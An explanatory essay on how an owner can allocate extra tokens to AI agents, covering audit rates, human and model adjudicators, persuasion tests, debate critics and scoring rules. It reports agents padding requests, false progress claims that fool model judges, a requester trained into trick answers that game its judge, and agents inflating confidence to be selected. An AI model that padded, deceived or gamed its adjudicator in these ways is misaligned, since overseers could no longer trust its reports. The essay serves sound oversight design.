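The idea comes from the economics of *costly state verification*, in which one party knows the facts and the other can pay to check them. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) traces it to Robert Townsend's 1979 work and Douglas Gale and Martin Hellwig's 1985 study of debt contracts. In such a model, a lender decides when to pay to inspect the borrower's accounts.

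Much of that work relies on money payments. A closer match for language models is a setting where the owner can only withhold the resource. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) includes a case with one agent who always wants more and receives nothing if caught lying. The audit probability for each claim is then

1 − (smallest grant available) / (grant for this claim).

If the smallest claim brings 100,000 tokens and the agent values every token equally, the owner must audit half of the 200,000-token claims and three-quarters of the 400,000-token claims. These rates are high because an agent caught making a false claim loses only the 100,000 tokens it could have received honestly.

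An owner can save effort by choosing which requests to audit. In *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (2024), where the owner can check only a few claims, there is no point in auditing a claimant who would receive nothing anyway. Malenko (2019), in *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting*, finds that under certain conditions the best arrangement gives a manager an account for small projects, refills it over time, and funds projects above a threshold separately after an audit. Harris and Raviv (1998), in *Capital Budgeting and Delegation*, find that headquarters delegates more when investigating proposals costs more. All these models describe people in organisations, but for agents they suggest letting small extensions through from a running allowance and concentrating checks on large ones.

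### What the audit formula assumes

The formula holds only if the owner can take back the gain. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) distinguishes audits before a grant, when the owner can still withhold everything, from audits afterwards, when the owner has less left to withhold as punishment. A padded grant makes an agent more likely to finish its task, and a later audit can't undo a finished task. If the agent keeps its gain, the required audit rate is *g*/*F*. For a penalty of nine times the gain, this raises the rate only from 10% to about 11%, but a penalty smaller than the gain no longer deters padding at any audit rate.

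It also assumes that an audit always detects padding. If an audit detects only half of the padded requests, the owner has to double the audit rate. Padding is hard to detect because the auditor must reconstruct what the agent could have known when it made the request. Leftover tokens are weak evidence of padding, since an honest safety margin can leave most of a grant unused.

Wrongful findings are worse than missed ones because they also reduce the reward for honesty. Suppose audits catch 80% of padded requests but also wrongly flag 20% of honest ones, and the penalty is still nine times the gain *g*. The audit rate must then rise to about 16% to deter padding. At that rate, an honest agent expects to lose 0.29*g* per request, so it has a reason to ask for less than it needs or not to ask at all.

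The gain from padding varies too. In the earlier example with 100 points for a finished task, padding a request from 200,000 tokens to 400,000 gains the agent 10 points, and padding it from 100,000 to 200,000 gains it 30. With a penalty of 90 points, the owner has to audit 10% of requests in the first case and 25% in the second, although the second involves fewer extra tokens. An owner who doesn't know the gain has to set the rate for the largest plausible one. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) considers many agents that respond to one another as well as to the audits. It shows how to compute audit rates that are nearly optimal against the worst outcome the agents' strategies could produce. Computing the exact optimal rates is impossible in that model.

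It is uncertain whether language models weigh a rare penalty as the formula requires. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that all the models tested made risk-averse choices. A risk-averse agent would need fewer audits, because a small chance of a large loss deters it more than the average loss would. But the models in the confidence experiments described earlier paid little attention to penalties. Sreenivas and Larson also replaced their simulated learners with language models, told them to maximise profit, and showed them their last 20 decisions. The models changed their behaviour less sharply than the theory predicts, and some often chose the wrong option just below the point where the contract should have changed their choice. An owner should therefore test different stated audit rates, as with the charge for unused tokens, before relying on 10%.

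The owner must also keep auditing after padding stops. If audits deter all padding, they will find none, and the owner will be tempted to save money by stopping them. Agents, or the developers who train them, could then learn that padding is safe again. *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending* (2025) models this problem with an administrator who inspects agencies until they have earned enough trust. In the model, some agencies always carry out their projects, while others do so only when it benefits them.

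In that model, cheaper inspections lead unreliable agencies to carry out fewer of their projects while under inspection. Suppose half the agencies are reliable. If an inspection costs a fifth of what is at stake, the unreliable agencies carry out a quarter of their projects while under inspection, but if it costs a tenth, they carry out only a ninth. This is because a cheaper inspection makes the administrator demand stronger evidence before it relaxes, and a clean result is strong evidence only if unreliable agencies seldom achieve one. The administrator is still better off, because the agencies that keep their funding are more likely to be reliable. An owner who makes audits cheaper might likewise see more failed audits at first, even though the scheme has improved.

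### People and models as adjudicators

A person's time can cost more than the tokens an agent requests. At an assumed $60 an hour, five minutes on a request costs $5, while Avilla's entire market brief cost $1.83. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three language models make 5,003 judgements of essays, chatbot replies and similar texts. This cost about $1.80 to $20 per model and took 14 to 105 minutes, with many requests running at once. A classifier called Jev, which returns probabilities without reasoning, did the same work for six cents in 29 seconds. Jev was significantly less accurate than the language models in only four of 27 comparisons. A long coding run takes more reading than an essay, so a budget adjudicator would cost more per decision.

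Anthropic reduces the compute its permission checks use by splitting them into two stages. A quick filter gives a yes or no without reasoning, and only the actions it flags go to a second, slower check. On 10,000 real actions, the quick filter flagged 8.5% of harmless ones, and the second check cut wrongful blocks to 0.4%. If a budget channel had a quick check of 500 tokens and a full check of 10,000, and 8.5% of requests needed the full check, it would use an average of 1,350 tokens per request. However, Anthropic's second stage also let more dangerous actions through, and the whole system missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions that went too far.

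Waiting for a person also stops the work. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with the automatic reviewer. In their illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions need review. The reviewer denies seven, the agent finds a safer route in four of those cases, and a person has to step in in the other three. If the adjudicator explained why it refused a budget request, the agent could likewise propose a smaller grant or save its partial work.

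The reviewer in that system approves about 99% of requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding tool approve 97% of permission prompts. High approval rates alone don't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. To test attention more directly, Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary prompt. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

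These are a vendor's figures about its own product, and testers may care less about someone else's code than its owner would. Still, the decline over a session is a reason not to send every small request to a person. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may just prefer a different plan, but the figure suggests that people do pay attention to rare, substantial decisions. A request for 300,000 tokens with test results attached could be more like a plan than a permission prompt, if such requests are rare.

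Model adjudicators don't tire in this way, but they tend to share one another's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. An adjudicator built on the worker's own model may therefore make the same mistake of judging a fix to be nearly done. Among Ramp's controllers, GPT-5.4 scored lowest when given only the snapshot, and it was judging runs by GPT-5.4, though with 100 cases that could be chance.

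Using a different kind of model does not reliably solve this. Rao and Callison-Burch found that when Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50% agreement. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that mixing models removes errors specific to one model but not errors caused by the difficulty of the case.

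A vote among adjudicators helps less when they make the same errors. If three adjudicators are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If they always err together, the error rate stays at 20% and the owner pays for three decisions. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), combining four judges helped because their biases partly cancelled, but they split two to two on 27% of conversations, and the result depended on how the researchers counted those ties. In a budget channel, counting ties as approvals would let more padded requests through, while counting them as refusals would block more honest ones.

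People are more useful here. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests on graded scales, the automatic judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels, so a person who audits a random sample could find mistakes that several models make together. At five minutes each, auditing 10% of 1,000 requests takes about eight hours, compared with 83 hours for all of them. The testers' attention faded quickly, so the owner would do better to spread those 100 audits over several days than to give them to one person in a single sitting.

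## Testing adjudicators with persuasive and deceptive justifications

An adjudicator can decide ordinary requests accurately and still approve almost any request that an agent argues for skilfully. When few agents are trying to persuade the adjudicator, those that sound confident about their progress have usually made some, so an adjudicator that relies on tone will often be right. Once a confident tone gets agents more tokens, it stops being informative, as does any other claim the adjudicator can't verify. Accuracy measured on the earlier requests doesn't reveal this problem.

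*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found this gap with agents that carry out tasks on websites. Nine models used an agent's screenshots, actions and written reasoning to judge whether it had completed its task. Most were about equally accurate on the original records. When the researchers rewrote only the reasoning, all the judges judged more of the failed runs successful, but some were affected far more than others, and their original accuracy did not predict which ones.

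### Building the test

The owner first needs requests with a known right answer. The owner can get them by saving the workspaces of runs that stopped at their limits, resuming each one several times with a generous budget, and recording how often it succeeds and how many tokens it uses. The approval rule given earlier then determines whether the amount requested was worth granting. A standard task that stops unfinished at 100,000 tokens needs another 150,000 on average, so resuming it ten times uses about 1.5 million. The owner can save tokens by dropping a case if the first few resumed runs give mixed results, though the remaining cases will be easier to judge than real ones. Some cases should involve padding, where more tokens are justified but fewer than the agent asks for. Trimming such a request to the right amount counts as a correct decision.

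The owner then writes four justifications for each workspace.

| Version | Content |
|---|---|
| Plain | The facts on the form, without argument |
| Honestly argued | The same facts and the best true case for approval |
| Persuasive | The same facts as the plain version, worded to win approval |
| False | At least one claim that the workspace contradicts |

The workspace, the amount requested and the independent estimate stay the same in every version of the justification, and the adjudicator sees each version in a new conversation. A person should check that the persuasive version adds no facts. The persuasive version should also have a short and a long form, to separate the effect of tone from the effect of length.

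Rewriting finished runs is better than telling a live agent to be persuasive, because an instruction about style can also change what the agent does. In a preliminary experiment for *Gaming the Judge*, two agents tried the same 50 tasks, one told to report problems plainly and the other to play them down. They succeeded about equally often, but two judges overestimated the second agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points. In the main experiment, the researchers kept the actions and screenshots fixed so that only the style would vary.

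In the next part of the test, a requester that is refused reads the reason and rewrites its justification, up to three times. It does no more work between attempts, so the right answer stays the same. Approvals will rise partly by chance. If an adjudicator wrongly approves a request 10% of the time, independently at each attempt, the request has a 34% chance of at least one approval in four attempts. The owner should therefore also resubmit the original text unchanged. If approvals rise more with the revised text than with the original, the difference is the effect of persuasion.

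Finally, the owner holds back some cases until all changes to the adjudicator are finished. These cases should include new kinds of persuasion as well as new tasks. Otherwise the adjudicator may do well only because it has learned to recognise one style of persuasion.

### Measuring the effect of wording

The *wrongful approval rate* is the share of unjustified requests that the adjudicator approves, and the *wrongful refusal rate* is the share of justified requests that it refuses. The *wording effect* is the change in approvals between the plain and persuasive versions of the same requests.

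The table uses invented numbers for 100 justified and 100 unjustified requests. Its last column measures how well the adjudicator tells the two groups apart, whatever its general leniency. This measure, *d′*, comes from signal detection theory:

*d′* = *z*(approval rate of justified requests) − *z*(approval rate of unjustified requests),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A *d′* of zero means guessing.

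| Justification | Justified requests approved | Unjustified requests approved | Correct decisions | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80 | 20 | 80% | 1.68 |
| Honestly argued | 88 | 24 | 82% | 1.88 |
| Persuasive | 90 | 36 | 77% | 1.64 |
| False | 92 | 52 | 70% | 1.35 |

Persuasive wording lowers accuracy by only three points but raises wrongful approvals from 20% to 36%. In a channel where 90% of requests are justified, the same change would raise accuracy from 80% to about 87%, because the adjudicator would refuse fewer justified requests. An owner who tracked only accuracy would think the adjudicator had improved.

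In this example, persuasive wording hardly changes *d′*, so it mainly makes the adjudicator more lenient. A stricter threshold could bring wrongful approvals of persuasive requests back to 20%, but the adjudicator would then approve only about 64 of the 100 justified requests in plain wording. Honest agents would have to write persuasively to get what they need. False claims also lower *d′*, and changing the threshold cannot correct that.

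*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) applies the same distinction to models that judge answers about images. With the image, question and answer fixed, ordinary plausible explanations shifted judgements about as much, on average, as deliberately persuasive ones. An agent that sincerely explains a mistaken plan could therefore also mislead an adjudicator. This is one reason to test honestly argued requests.

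Small samples can hide a real effect. A rise from 20 to 36 wrongful approvals might consist of 18 decisions that changed to approval and two that changed to refusal. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about four times in 10,000. But a five-point rise made up of eight changes to approval and three to refusal would occur by chance about 23% of the time. An owner needs several hundred cases to detect effects of that size.

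### How far wording sways model judges

*Gaming the Judge* covered 800 recorded runs. Confident wording without new claims typically raised the rate of wrongful passes by 5 to 10 percentage points. False claims of progress raised it by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, two of the more susceptible judges. Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini were less susceptible, but blaming the website for invented problems still raised their rates by 7.8 and 7.5 points, which more than doubled o4-mini's rate. The judges often accepted a statement that the record of actions plainly contradicted. Replacing screenshots with written descriptions reduced the effect of false progress claims on GPT-4o from 27.3 points to 17.5, so difficulty in reading images explains only part of the effect. A budget adjudicator that reads test logs could have the same weakness.

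Claimed authority has had smaller effects. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 14 models mark incorrect maths solutions from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive sentence. They analysed four of these models in detail on six sets of problems, giving 24 combinations of model and problem set. A claim that an expert had endorsed the solution raised the average score in 18 combinations, and an appeal to the judge's own past decisions raised it in 22. The average increases were 2.5% and 3.6%, but these figures exclude the combinations where scores did not rise, so they overstate the typical effect. One of the larger judges, Qwen 2.5 72B, raised its average on one set from 3.48 to 3.59, which would change a decision only near the pass mark. Pleas for sympathy often lowered its scores. Combining appeals had a stronger effect than using one alone. Larger models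 were not clearly more resistant.

Those judges all date from 2025 or earlier, but newer models can be susceptible too. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 changed its financial recommendations in response to invented endorsements and false urgency, even though it had been given the user's financial constraints.

Length can sway a judge more than quality does. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one model learned both to solve maths problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem.

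There is little direct evidence on repeated appeals. In the closest experiment, Kenton and colleagues let the solver answer the critic before the judge ruled. With a deliberately weakened judge, the solver's replies became more emphatic and accusatory, yet the judge's decisions were more accurate than without them. With the standard judge, the extra round brought no benefit. The experiment does not show whether an adjudicator will eventually approve a request it has refused several times, because the solver was replying to an opponent and the judge ruled only once.

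### How far AI persuades people

A human adjudicator would not necessarily be safer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a conversation about a neutral topic did, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further.

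Another experiment gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Conversations with professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, while conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

Much of the advantage seems to come from writing more. The AI models wrote 294 words per message, and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, they persuaded no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were barely more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of its claims were false.

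These conversations concerned opinions and donations, and nobody could settle the matter by running a test. The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that hardly helps someone who must decide on a request within minutes. The results still support a short word limit on justifications. The unrestricted AI models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted ones made about 12. At half a minute per claim, a person would take more than 18 minutes to check the unrestricted models' claims and six minutes to check the restricted models' claims.

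### Changing what the adjudicator reads

An owner can hide the agent's prose completely, but honest requests then become harder to recognise. When *Gaming the Judge* removed all the agents' reasoning, most judges recognised fewer real successes, with a drop of up to about 13 percentage points for o4-mini. Without an explanation, a judge may not understand why the agent took a step. A budget adjudicator might likewise refuse a sensible request because the test results alone don't show what the agent plans to do next.

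*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes a compromise for systems that pay for advice. Software turns each free-form report into a record of claims, assumptions and sources. People can still read the persuasive wording, but it does not count as evidence. In a budget channel, the adjudicator would see the agent's plan alongside the verifiable claims discussed earlier.

A later audit needs a stricter separation, because the agent's wording should not influence the verdict on its own request. Let *L* be the most that a verdict can change the agent's score, and *ε* the most that the agent's text can change the probability of any verdict. Della Penna proves that this influence can reduce the advantage of honesty by up to 2*Lε*. Suppose that a verdict can change the score by up to 100 points, and that honesty would earn the agent 8 points more than padding if its text had no influence.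 With an *ε* of 0.05, the reduction can reach 10 points, so padding may earn more than honesty. Larger penalties don't solve this, because multiplying all the scores by ten raises the advantage to 80 points and the possible reduction to 100.

If the text stays visible, the owner can warn the adjudicator not to trust it. For false claims of progress, a warning reduced the rise in wrongful passes from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B, a small model. Listing the requirements for success before judging also helped, but less consistently. The judges that best resisted manipulation also missed real successes most often, and *Gaming the Judge* concludes that the remedies mainly made judges stricter, not better at telling success from failure.

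In that experiment, the judges drew up their own lists of requirements. An owner can instead fix an exact criterion, like the stopping rule on the request form, before the work starts. This leaves less room for interpretation, but it works only for tasks whose progress the owner can define in advance.

Training on past errors can greatly improve accuracy on familiar manipulations. Huang and colleagues trained small models on decisions with misleading material added to the evidence, and rewarded them for the choice that the clean evidence supported. Accuracy rose by up to 29 percentage points. However, the test manipulations were generated the same way as the training ones and were not adapted to the trained models. An owner who trains an adjudicator on last month's deceptive requests should expect a smaller gain against an agent that tries something new.

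### Having a second model argue against the request

In most budget channels, the adjudicator hears only from the agent that wants the tokens. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which judges were less accurate after hearing one advocate, who had to defend a wrong answer half the time, than after hearing two. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the advocate obscured relevant evidence. A critic with access to the workspace could point out what the request omits.

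Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested such a critic on programming problems and visual puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. In three of five pairings of models, the critic reduced wrongful approvals by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed wrongful refusals. It made no measurable difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked answers much less often after seeing a critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but before adding a critic, an owner can measure whether it recognises wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge keeps checking answers. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument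 added nothing measurable.

Even an effective critic can use more tokens than it saves. Suppose each critique uses 10,000 tokens and 100 of 1,000 requests are unjustified. Critiquing every request would use 10 million tokens and prevent seven to ten wrongful approvals, or at least a million tokens for each one prevented. If a wrongful approval wastes 200,000 tokens, the critic uses at least five times as many tokens as it saves. It would roughly break even if half the requests were unjustified, so the owner should use it only on large or doubtful requests.

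Debate between models has helped people more consistently than it has helped weaker models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single advocate did not improve it. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Larger panels of models did not significantly improve accuracy.

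Wording can affect a verdict even when an opponent replies. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. When one side used a manipulative style, such as unnecessary length or jargon, verdicts moved towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. No single style had a statistically significant effect on its own. The researchers kept only debates in which the style had changed at least one model judge's verdict, so the effect might be smaller in an average debate.

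Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed within each of the four stories, so the gap may exist because two of the stories were easier. In a budget channel, the owner could avoid any order bias by randomising whether the adjudicator reads the request or the critique first.

### What a passed test cannot show

If an adjudicator rejects all 100 false justifications in a test, the owner can be 95% confident that the adjudicator's true rate of wrongful approval is below about 3%, but only for similar cases from the same requester. A stronger requesting model may find arguments that the one used in the test could not. A requesting model that recognises the test may also withhold its best arguments.

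Training can teach a requester to exploit an adjudicator that did well at first. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model to win a fixed judge's approval without a critic, the judge's approvals kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's answers contained a trick unrelated to the mathematics. A test of the judge before training would not have revealed these problems.

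Training the critic alongside the solver kept the judge's accuracy stable for much longer. The solver's peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an exact answer checker replaced the judge. A critic that did not learn during training brought no such gain in preliminary runs, so owners have little reason to expect an off-the-shelf critic to keep up with a requester that is still learning. The learning critic also needed a word limit, and it raised petty objections even when instructed to confirm correct answers.

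The risk is greatest if a developer uses the adjudicator's approvals as a training reward. The developer can instead base the reward on the verified result of the work and the number of tokens used, which the agent's wording can't change. The owner should still repeat the test whenever the requesting model changes, using new cases and a requester at least as capable as the new model.

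## Scoring agents' forecasts of their own needs

An owner can avoid judging an agent's arguments by asking it for a forecast and grading the forecast once the work is done. Suppose an agent states a probability of 0.9 that 200,000 tokens will be enough. After the task, the owner can check the usage record to see whether they were. The owner grades the forecast with a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into points. A rule is *proper* if an agent gets its best expected score by stating its true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other answer has a worse expected score.

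### Scoring a probability

Some plausible rules are not proper. Suppose an agent states the probability that 200,000 tokens will be enough, and it loses points equal to the distance between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if they are enough and 0 if they aren't. If the agent believes 0.9 and says so, it expects to lose 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 points. If it states 1 instead, it expects to lose only 0.1, so the rule rewards it for exaggerating its confidence.

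The *Brier score* squares the distance. For a stated probability *p*,

score = 1 − (*p* − *y*)².

If the agent believes the probability is *q*, its expected score is

1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)².

The agent's answer affects only the last term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. An agent whose answer differs from its belief by *d* therefore loses *d*² on average. For example, an agent that believes 0.9 loses an average of 0.01 by answering 1 and 0.09 by answering 0.6.

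The middle term depends on the task. An honest agent expects to score 0.91 points when it thinks an outcome is 90% likely, but only 0.75 when it thinks the outcome is 50% likely, so ranking agents by raw score favours those with predictable work. Comparing scores within groups of similar tasks avoids most of this bias.

The *logarithmic score*, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also strictly proper. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers train language models on this score. That training has models predict the next piece of text, so it gives them no practice in forecasting their own token use.

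### Scoring an amount

A budget channel usually needs an amount, and the best amount to report depends on how the owner measures errors. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the best answer for several common measures. The last column shows these answers for the standard example.

| What the owner penalises | Best forecast | Standard example |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | The mean | 160,000 |
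| Absolute error | The median | 100,000 |
| Error as a share of actual use | A median that gives small outcomes extra weight | 100,000 |
| Error as a share of the forecast | A median that gives large outcomes extra weight | 200,000 |

An honest agent could therefore give three different figures for one task. If the owner asks for a "best estimate" and later grades it by percentage error, the agent may have given a low figure only because it guessed how the owner would grade it.

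Gneiting uses 100,000 simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price to show how misleading it can be to score forecasts with a measure they weren't made for. A statistician who knew exactly how the simulation generated prices forecast the mean each day. An optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The pessimist had a slightly smaller average absolute error than the statistician, and the optimist had the smallest error as a share of the forecast. When the statistician tailored the forecasts to each measure, they beat both rivals' forecasts on every measure. Gneiting concludes that an owner must either disclose the score in advance or name the quantity wanted, such as the mean or a particular quantile.

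Scoring a quantile forecast requires unequal penalties for underestimates and overestimates. To get the 80% quantile, the owner penalizes each token of underestimate four times as heavily as each token of overestimate. At that quantile, an extra token in the forecast is unneeded four times in five and needed once in five, so the expected penalties balance.

### Weitzman's bonus scheme

A Soviet reform of 1971 put a rule of this kind into factory bonuses. Managers had been understating what their factories could produce, because a low target was easier to meet. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, describes how the reform let them choose their own targets. The planners proposed a target and a bonus for meeting it. The factory could then pick a higher target, and its planned bonus rose by *β* for each unit it added. At the end, it gained *α* for each unit it produced above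 its own target and lost *γ* for each unit it fell short, with

*α* < *β* < *γ*.

Suppose a manager is certain of producing 100 units. A target of 100 earns 100*β*. A target of 90 earns 90*β* + 10*α*, which is less because *α* is smaller than *β*. A target of 110 earns 110*β* − 10*γ*, which is also less because *γ* is larger than *β*. The manager therefore does best by setting the target at 100, the true figure.

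Weitzman suggests that the scheme could also reveal the cost of a project, such as an experimental nuclear reactor, if cost counts as negative output. For an agent that requests *r* tokens and uses *c*, this turns the bonus into a charge:

- *βr* − *α*(*r* − *c*) if the agent uses no more than it requested,
- *βr* + *γ*(*c* − *r*) if it uses more.

To find the agent's best request, consider what one more requested token does. It costs *β*. If the task needs no more than *r*, the token comes back and earns *α*. If the task needs more, the token saves an overrun charge of *γ*. Let *F* be the probability that *r* is enough. One more token then changes the expected charge by

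*β* − *αF* − *γ*(1 − *F*).

This is negative while *F* is low, so the agent gains by asking for more, until

*F* = (*γ* − *β*)/(*γ* − *α*).

The best request is therefore the quantile of need given by that fraction. With *α* = 0.5, *β* = 1 and *γ* = 3, the fraction is 2/2.5, so the best request is the 80% quantile. The table shows expected charges at these prices for three agents with different beliefs about a task.

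| Request | Standard odds | Sure that 100,000 is enough | Has ruled out 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 280,000 | **100,000** | 550,000 |
| 200,000 | **230,000** | 150,000 | 350,000 |
| 400,000 | 280,000 | 250,000 | **325,000** |

An agent with the standard odds does best to request 200,000. Requesting 400,000 or 100,000 instead lowers its expected score by 50,000 points. An agent that has read the code and knows the task is small does best to request 100,000, and one that has already found the task harder than expected does best to request 400,000. The same three scoring rates lead each agent to the honest figure, so the owner doesn't need an independent estimate or access to the agent's evidence.

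The charge can also be split into a part for usage and a penalty for forecast error. At these rates, the agent is charged one point for each token it uses, plus a penalty of 0.5 points for each token it requests but doesn't use and 2 points for each token of overrun. This is the lopsided penalty described above, with its four-to-one ratio. For the honest request of 200,000 tokens, the penalty adds an average of 70,000 points to the 160,000 charged for usage.

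### What the charge needs in order to work

The formula penalizes overruns, so the agent must be able to use more tokens than it requested. In practice it would draw the extra tokens from a shared pool and be penalized for them at the higher rate. The task then finishes regardless of how much the agent requested, so how badly it wants to finish no longer affects its best request.

A hard limit at the requested amount changes this. An agent that needs more than it requested fails the task and loses *L* points instead of incurring an overrun charge. Its expected loss is then 100,000 + 0.4*L* for a request of 100,000, 170,000 + 0.1*L* for 200,000, and 280,000 for 400,000. The honest request of 200,000 is best only if *L* lies between about 233,000 and 1.1 million points, so the owner must again infer how much the agent values finishing.

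Weitzman recommends setting the prices in proportion to real costs and benefits. For tokens, *β* would be the cost of reserving one in advance, *γ* the cost of finding one at short notice, and *α* the value of one returned unused. If returned tokens are almost as useful as new ones, *α* might be 0.9. The honest request is then the 95% quantile, which rises to 400,000. If they come back too late for most other tasks, *α* might be 0.1, and the honest request is the 69% quantile, or 200,000.

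An agent that dislikes large losses will request more than the formula predicts. If an agent with the standard odds requests 200,000 tokens, it loses 150,000 or 200,000 points in nine cases out of ten and 800,000 in the tenth. If it requests 400,000, it never loses more than 400,000. A cautious agent may accept the higher average loss to avoid the worst case, and its request would look padded even though the agent is forecasting honestly. Weitzman finds that risk-averse factories likewise choose easier targets. Owners can reduce this tendency by lowering *γ*, but they have to find the right adjustment by trial and error.

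Soviet guidelines for the scheme required *γ* to be at least 30% above *β* and *α* at least 30% below it. At exactly those margins, a factory's best target is the median outcome, which it would miss half the time. There is little evidence of how the scheme worked in practice. Weitzman, writing a few years after the reform began, had only sporadic reports, some of them about factories that had trouble understanding or applying the procedure. His result is mathematical and assumes that managers maximise their bonus, so it applies to an agent only if the agent responds to points in the same way.

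### When the forecast decides who gets the tokens

Proper scoring rules require that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), John McCarthy stated this condition in 1956. The forecaster must also care only about the score. A budget channel breaks this second condition if tokens are scarce and the adjudicator uses the forecasts to choose which tasks to fund.

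Suppose several agents want extra tokens and the adjudicator funds those with the highest stated chance of finishing. An agent believes its chance is 0.55, and the cutoff is just under 0.60. Being selected is worth 10 points to it, and the owner multiplies the Brier score by a weight *η* of 100. Inflating the forecast by 0.05 costs 100 × 0.05² = 0.25 points and gains 10. In general, inflating by *d* pays whenever selection is worth more than

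*ηd*².

In this case, that includes any inflation up to 0.32. A heavier weight narrows the range but never eliminates it. Even with *η* at 1,000, an agent within 0.1 of the cutoff still gains by lying, because the penalty for a small lie is tiny and being selected earns the full prize.

Weitzman's charge has the same weakness, but it can lead an agent to understate its need. Suppose the adjudicator funds only requests of up to 200,000 tokens. An agent that has ruled out a need of 100,000 should honestly ask for 400,000, which would be refused. Asking for 200,000 instead raises its expected charge by only 25,000 points, as the table of charges shows. If being funded is worth more than that to the agent, it will ask for 200,000 and overrun later.

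In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the threshold problem on language models. Each of 200 web-search queries went to six agents, two each built on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent found documents and stated its confidence that they were relevant. A platform would use only the two most confident agents' results. The researchers kept the documents and original confidence fixed, then asked each model for a final confidence figure under three descriptions of what was at stake.

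| Stated stakes | Average change in confidence | Agents below the cutoff that moved above it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (baseline) | 0% |
| Selection | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Selection and a Brier score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The agents exaggerated without being told to, and their only reward was a point promised in the prompt. Models do not respond to every stated incentive. Ramp's coding agents had ignored both a token budget and a threatened loss of marks. These agents did respond, perhaps because the prompt asked for a single number and tied the reward directly to it.

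The Brier score helped, but probably not for the theoretical reason. In these experiments, selection was worth one point and the score had a weight of one, so inflating a forecast by less than 1 to get selected raised the expected payoff. A model that calculated its payoffs would therefore have crossed the cutoff whenever it could. In a further test, the models could consult a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible answer, and 75.3% then crossed the cutoff under the same rule. More capable models could well work out these payoffs without the tool.

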